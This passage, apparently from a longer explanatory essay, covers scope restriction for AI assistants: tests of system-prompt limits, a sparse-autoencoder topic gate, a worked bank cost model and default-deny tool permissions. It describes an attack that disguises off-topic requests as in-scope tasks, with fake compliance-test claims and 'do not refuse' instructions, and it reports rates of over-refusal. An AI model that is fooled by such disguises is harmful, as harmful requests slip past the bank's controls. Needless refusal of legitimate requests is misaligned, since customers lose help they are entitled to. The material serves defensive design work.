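Lei and colleagues tested system prompts on 20 open models and six commercial ones. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including BankHelper and a travel-booking assistant, and gave each one 50 questions within its scope. They took 3,351 short off-topic questions from a test of school and professional knowledge, on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy.

They also had a language model disguise every off-topic question as a task for the assistant. For BankHelper, an anatomy question might become a request to classify a transaction, with the possible answers listed as menu codes. The disguised version often includes a claim that the reply is part of a compliance test and an instruction not to refuse. The table gives the English results for seven models.

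| Model | In-scope questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.7% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

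The best commercial models in 2025 were already good at answering only in-scope questions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused two of the 1,050 in-scope questions and answered about one in 20 out-of-scope ones. GPT-5 did well on plain questions but much worse on disguised ones. Mistral handled disguised questions better than most open models but refused more than a quarter of in-scope questions. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 shows that general ability doesn't guarantee it.

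The disguised questions were a deliberate attack, so the rates measured on them don't apply to ordinary traffic. The off-topic questions were also harmless, and a bank loses little if its assistant answers one about anatomy. The results still matter because a harmful off-topic request could use the same disguise.

Answering one disguised off-topic question can make a model less likely to refuse plain ones later in the conversation. Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation but only 53 percent after it had answered a disguised one. A separate gate that reads each new message by itself would avoid this problem, but it would lack the context needed to judge a message such as "And the other one?"

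#### Two changes to the prompt

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two instructions after the user's message. The first tells the model to forget the text above, return to the system prompt, and decide whether to answer. The second tells it to reduce the message to the shortest equivalent question before deciding. Both make the model write yes or no before its answer, so it effectively acts as its own scope gate. This table shows the effect of returning to the system prompt.

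| Model | In-scope questions refused, before and after | Disguised questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% → 1.7% | 95.8% → 14.6% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15.4% → 13.8% | 76.1% → 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 36.7% → 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% → 62.9% | 81.8% → 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 62.7% → 6.2% |

One added instruction nearly solved the problem for Qwen-3 30B but made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43 percent of in-scope questions. The effect also depends on language. With the same instruction, Mistral's refusals of in-scope questions fell from 27 to 20 percent in English but rose from 33 to 81 percent in Hindi. Shortening the question instead usually had a milder effect. It reduced the share of disguised questions that GPT-5 answered to 25.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 18 percent of in-scope questions.

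Longer system prompts helped less. Llama 3.3 refused 18 percent of plain off-topic questions with only the first part of its prompt, 85 percent with six parts, and 71 percent with all eight. It never refused more than 5 percent of the disguised off-topic questions.

Fine-tuning backfired in this study. The team trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants to try to teach them to respect any scope they were given. Afterward, Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 60 percent to 3 percent. Yunis and colleagues had an easier task because they trained each model for one fixed scope. The training data may also have contributed. The model wrote its own example answers to in-scope questions without seeing a system prompt, so training on them may have taught it to ignore the prompt.

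### Learning the scope from permitted examples alone

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a gate that needs no off-topic examples. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as business acquisitions.

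The gate works in four steps:

1. It runs a text through the model and, at each layer, averages the features over all the tokens.
2. It drops features that are common in every kind of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest.
3. It counts, over the permitted examples, how often feature *i* at one layer comes with feature *j* at the next.
4. It scores a new text by how unusual its pairs of features are, and refuses texts whose score is too high.

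The estimated probability that *j* follows *i* is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + *α*) / (*N*(*i*) + *αD*),

where *C* counts the pair in the permitted examples, *N* counts all pairs that start with *i*, and *D* is the number of features, about 16,000. The small constant *α* keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of −log *p* over all pairs and layers.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested the gate on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They compared it with another method that learns only from permitted examples. That method fine-tunes a copy of the model on those examples, then measures how much more probable a new text is under the copy than under the original. The table shows how many permitted texts each method would refuse with its threshold set to catch 95 percent of the texts that aren't permitted.

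| Permitted texts, and what the gate should refuse | Feature gate, 2B | Feature gate, 9B | Comparison, 2B | Comparison, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| One section of the news; the other three (average) | 36% | 47% | 73% | 75% |
| Music, book and film requests; weather and restaurants | 15% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| 150 kinds of request; anything else | 83% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

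Neither method was reliably better. The feature gate did well on news sections but much worse than the other method when the off-topic texts came from a different source. The last row, from the CLINC150 dataset, is probably closest to a real assistant's traffic because it includes banking and customer support. On that dataset, both methods would refuse about half or more of legitimate requests. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute their gate's failure to features that were too coarse to separate so many specific purposes.

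Some of the mistakes come from overlapping categories, which a better gate wouldn't fix. When the permitted subject was business news, the gate accepted articles about Intel's profits and Gateway's losses, which the dataset labels as technology but which are also about business. The researchers also warn that wrong refusals may be more common for some groups of users or topics than for others.

### The bank with a scope gate

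Suppose the bank adds a scope gate that wrongly rejects 2 percent of legitimate requests and wrongly accepts 10 percent of off-topic ones. Of the 30 detectors, 22 look for harms that have nothing to do with banking, such as requests for malware, so the bank removes them. The other eight stay, each with the usual 0.5 percent false alarm rate. If all errors are independent, the share of legitimate messages the bank refuses is

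1 − 0.98 × 0.995⁸ = 5.9 percent,

compared with 14.0 percent for the 30 detectors alone.

To count misses, the bank also needs to know how many harmful messages are off topic and how many are in scope. As before, 900 of the 1,000 are spread evenly over the 30 harms with detectors, which puts 660 off topic and 240 in scope. Suppose half of the other 100, which no detector covers, are also off topic. The table ignores the few in-scope harmful messages that the gate stops by accident.

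| Policy | Legitimate messages refused per day | Harmful messages let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 detectors, no gate | 139,500 (14.0%) | 190 |
| Gate and 8 detectors | 58,500 (5.9%) | 145 |
| Gate and all 30 detectors | 156,700 (15.7%) | 86 |

The gate and eight detectors do better than the full set of 30 detectors on both measures. All of the reduction in false alarms comes from removing the other 22 detectors, so if the bank keeps them, the gate only adds refusals.

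#### When the result reverses

Adding a gate and removing *d* detectors reduces false alarms only if the gate's own false alarm rate is below

1 − 0.995ᵈ.

For 22 detectors, this is 10.4 percent. The probe in Yunis and colleagues' study would pass in one test, at 4 percent, and fail in the other, at 19 percent. A gate at 2 percent has to replace at least five detectors.

The gate is less useful when the detectors raise fewer false alarms. If the bank had already limited the combined false-alarm rate of all 30 detectors to 1 percent, replacing 22 of them with this gate would raise the total to about 2.3 percent. The gate would also raise the total if the detectors' false alarms overlapped almost completely.

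The calculation also assumes that customers ask only about banking. Some may ask for other harmless help that the bank would want to give, such as with a letter to a landlord. The gate refuses 90 percent of those requests. If they make up more than about 10 percent of harmless messages, the gate and eight detectors refuse more harmless messages than the 30 detectors did.

The number of harmful messages let through depends on the share of off-topic requests that the gate wrongly accepts, *a*. With half of the uncovered harm off topic, it is

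74 + 710*a*.

The 74 are in-scope messages, made up of 24 that the remaining detectors miss and 50 that have no detector. At *a* = 10 percent the total is 145, and above about 16 percent it exceeds the 190 that the original stack lets through. If everyone with a harmful off-topic request disguised it, and the gate did as badly as GPT-5 on disguised questions, about 334 would get through. Removing detectors is therefore risky if the bank expects deliberate attacks.

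The gate stops 90 percent of uncovered harm that is off topic and none that is in scope. If all 100 uncovered messages concerned banking, the gate and eight detectors would let through 190 harmful messages, as many as the 30 detectors. The bank should examine its assumption about the share of uncovered harm that concerns banking most carefully. People who want to commit fraud have good reason to ask a bank's assistant about banking, while people who want malware have little reason to choose that assistant.

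The gate's mistaken refusals would at least be easy to find and learn from. It would refuse about 20,000 legitimate messages a day and about 640 harmful ones, so nearly every refusal an employee reads would be a mistake.

### Where refusing by default fits badly

A general assistant has no list of permitted uses. People ask it for recipes, legal explanations and help with grief, and much of its value comes from uses its developers didn't foresee. A list broad enough to include all of these would exclude almost nothing. For conversation with such an assistant, the only practical choice is to allow requests by default and run detectors for known harms, and the developer has to keep looking for harms the detectors don't cover.

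Even a narrow assistant's scope has no exact boundary. A customer who asks whether her card works in Japan is asking about banking. If she then asks how much cash people usually carry there, the question is about travel but also about how much to withdraw. Two employees could easily disagree about whether that question is in scope, and a gate trained on their labels would learn to treat similar questions inconsistently.

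A scope gate is also a detector, with its own misses and false alarms. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument assumed a mechanism that applies its rules correctly. Even if the bank's policy is to refuse everything outside banking, requests that the gate misclassifies as banking will still reach the model.

A wrong refusal can also be dangerous. If a customer writes that he can't go on and doesn't mention his account, a gate would classify the message as off topic, and he would get BankHelper's fixed reply that it can only help with balances, cards and general banking questions. The BankHelper prompt has no exception for emergencies.

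### Tool calls can be listed

The case for default-deny is much stronger when an assistant acts through tools. A bank can list every tool its agent needs, the arguments each tool accepts, and the conditions for its use. It can then write these as rules in an access-control language such as Cedar, so that everything else is refused, and check the rules with a solver.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that security needs deterministic checks because a language model follows instructions only with some probability. If a model blocks forbidden actions 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for prompts that get through the other 1 percent. But an attacker can't get an agent to call a tool it has no permission to call, however the prompt is worded.

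But the right permissions can change with the task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it. No developer wrote a permission list for either task in advance, so the system has to derive one from the request. If it uses a language model to do this, the list may be wrong even though the system enforces it exactly. Permissions are easier to set for a bank's agent because its tasks repeat, so employees can write them beforehand.

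The tools also have to correspond to meaningful actions. A rule can permit "transfer up to $500 between the customer's own accounts", but an agent that operates a web browser only clicks and types. A rule about clicks can't distinguish paying a bill from closing an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what the click would do.

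A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent every harm. If a scammer persuades a customer to send $400 to a new account, and the bank permits transfers of that size, every tool call follows the rules. The bank therefore still needs a way to recognise scams.

### A mixed design

These differences suggest using each default where it works best. The bank could refuse tool calls by default, use a scope gate for topics, and keep a short blocklist for harms within banking. Australia's combination of approved software and a blocklist has the same structure.

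A message would go through the following checks:

1. The self-harm detector reads every message first. If it fires, the customer gets the crisis reply, whether or not the message concerns banking.
2. The scope gate decides whether the message belongs to the assistant's purpose. If it doesn't, the customer gets a short reply that explains what the assistant can do and how to reach a person.
3. The other seven detectors look for harms that can occur in banking conversations, such as scams and threats against staff.
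4. The model writes an answer, and the gateway refuses any tool call that no rule permits.
5. An output filter checks the reply.

Running the self-harm detector first changes what a person in danger receives but not the 5.9 percent, because the order of independent checks doesn't affect how many messages at least one of them stops. The output filter would add some false alarms.

The design can stop a disguised request at several points. Suppose a user gets a request for malware past the gate by presenting it as a test of the bank's payment system. The agent can't run the code because it has no tool for running programs. It could still write the code, though, and the banking detectors alone might not stop the reply. The bank should therefore keep detectors for a few severe off-topic harms. Three detectors, each set to a false alarm rate of 0.03 percent, would add less than 0.1 percentage points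 to the bank's refusal rate, though they would miss more harmful content than they would at a higher false alarm rate.

The bank could give the gate two thresholds and let the assistant answer messages that score between them without access to any tools. The customer who asks how much cash to take to Japan would get an answer. If the gate misjudged one of these messages, the assistant might give a bad reply, but it couldn't transfer money.

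NIST's advice to start in monitoring mode also applies to the gate, which the bank could run in log-only mode for a few weeks. If the gate would have refused none of 149 randomly chosen legitimate messages, the bank could be 95 percent confident that the gate's false alarm rate is below 2 percent. The bank could also review the messages the gate would have refused to find permitted subjects it forgot to list. The 22 detectors should stay in place until this trial ends, because removing them is safe only if the gate works.
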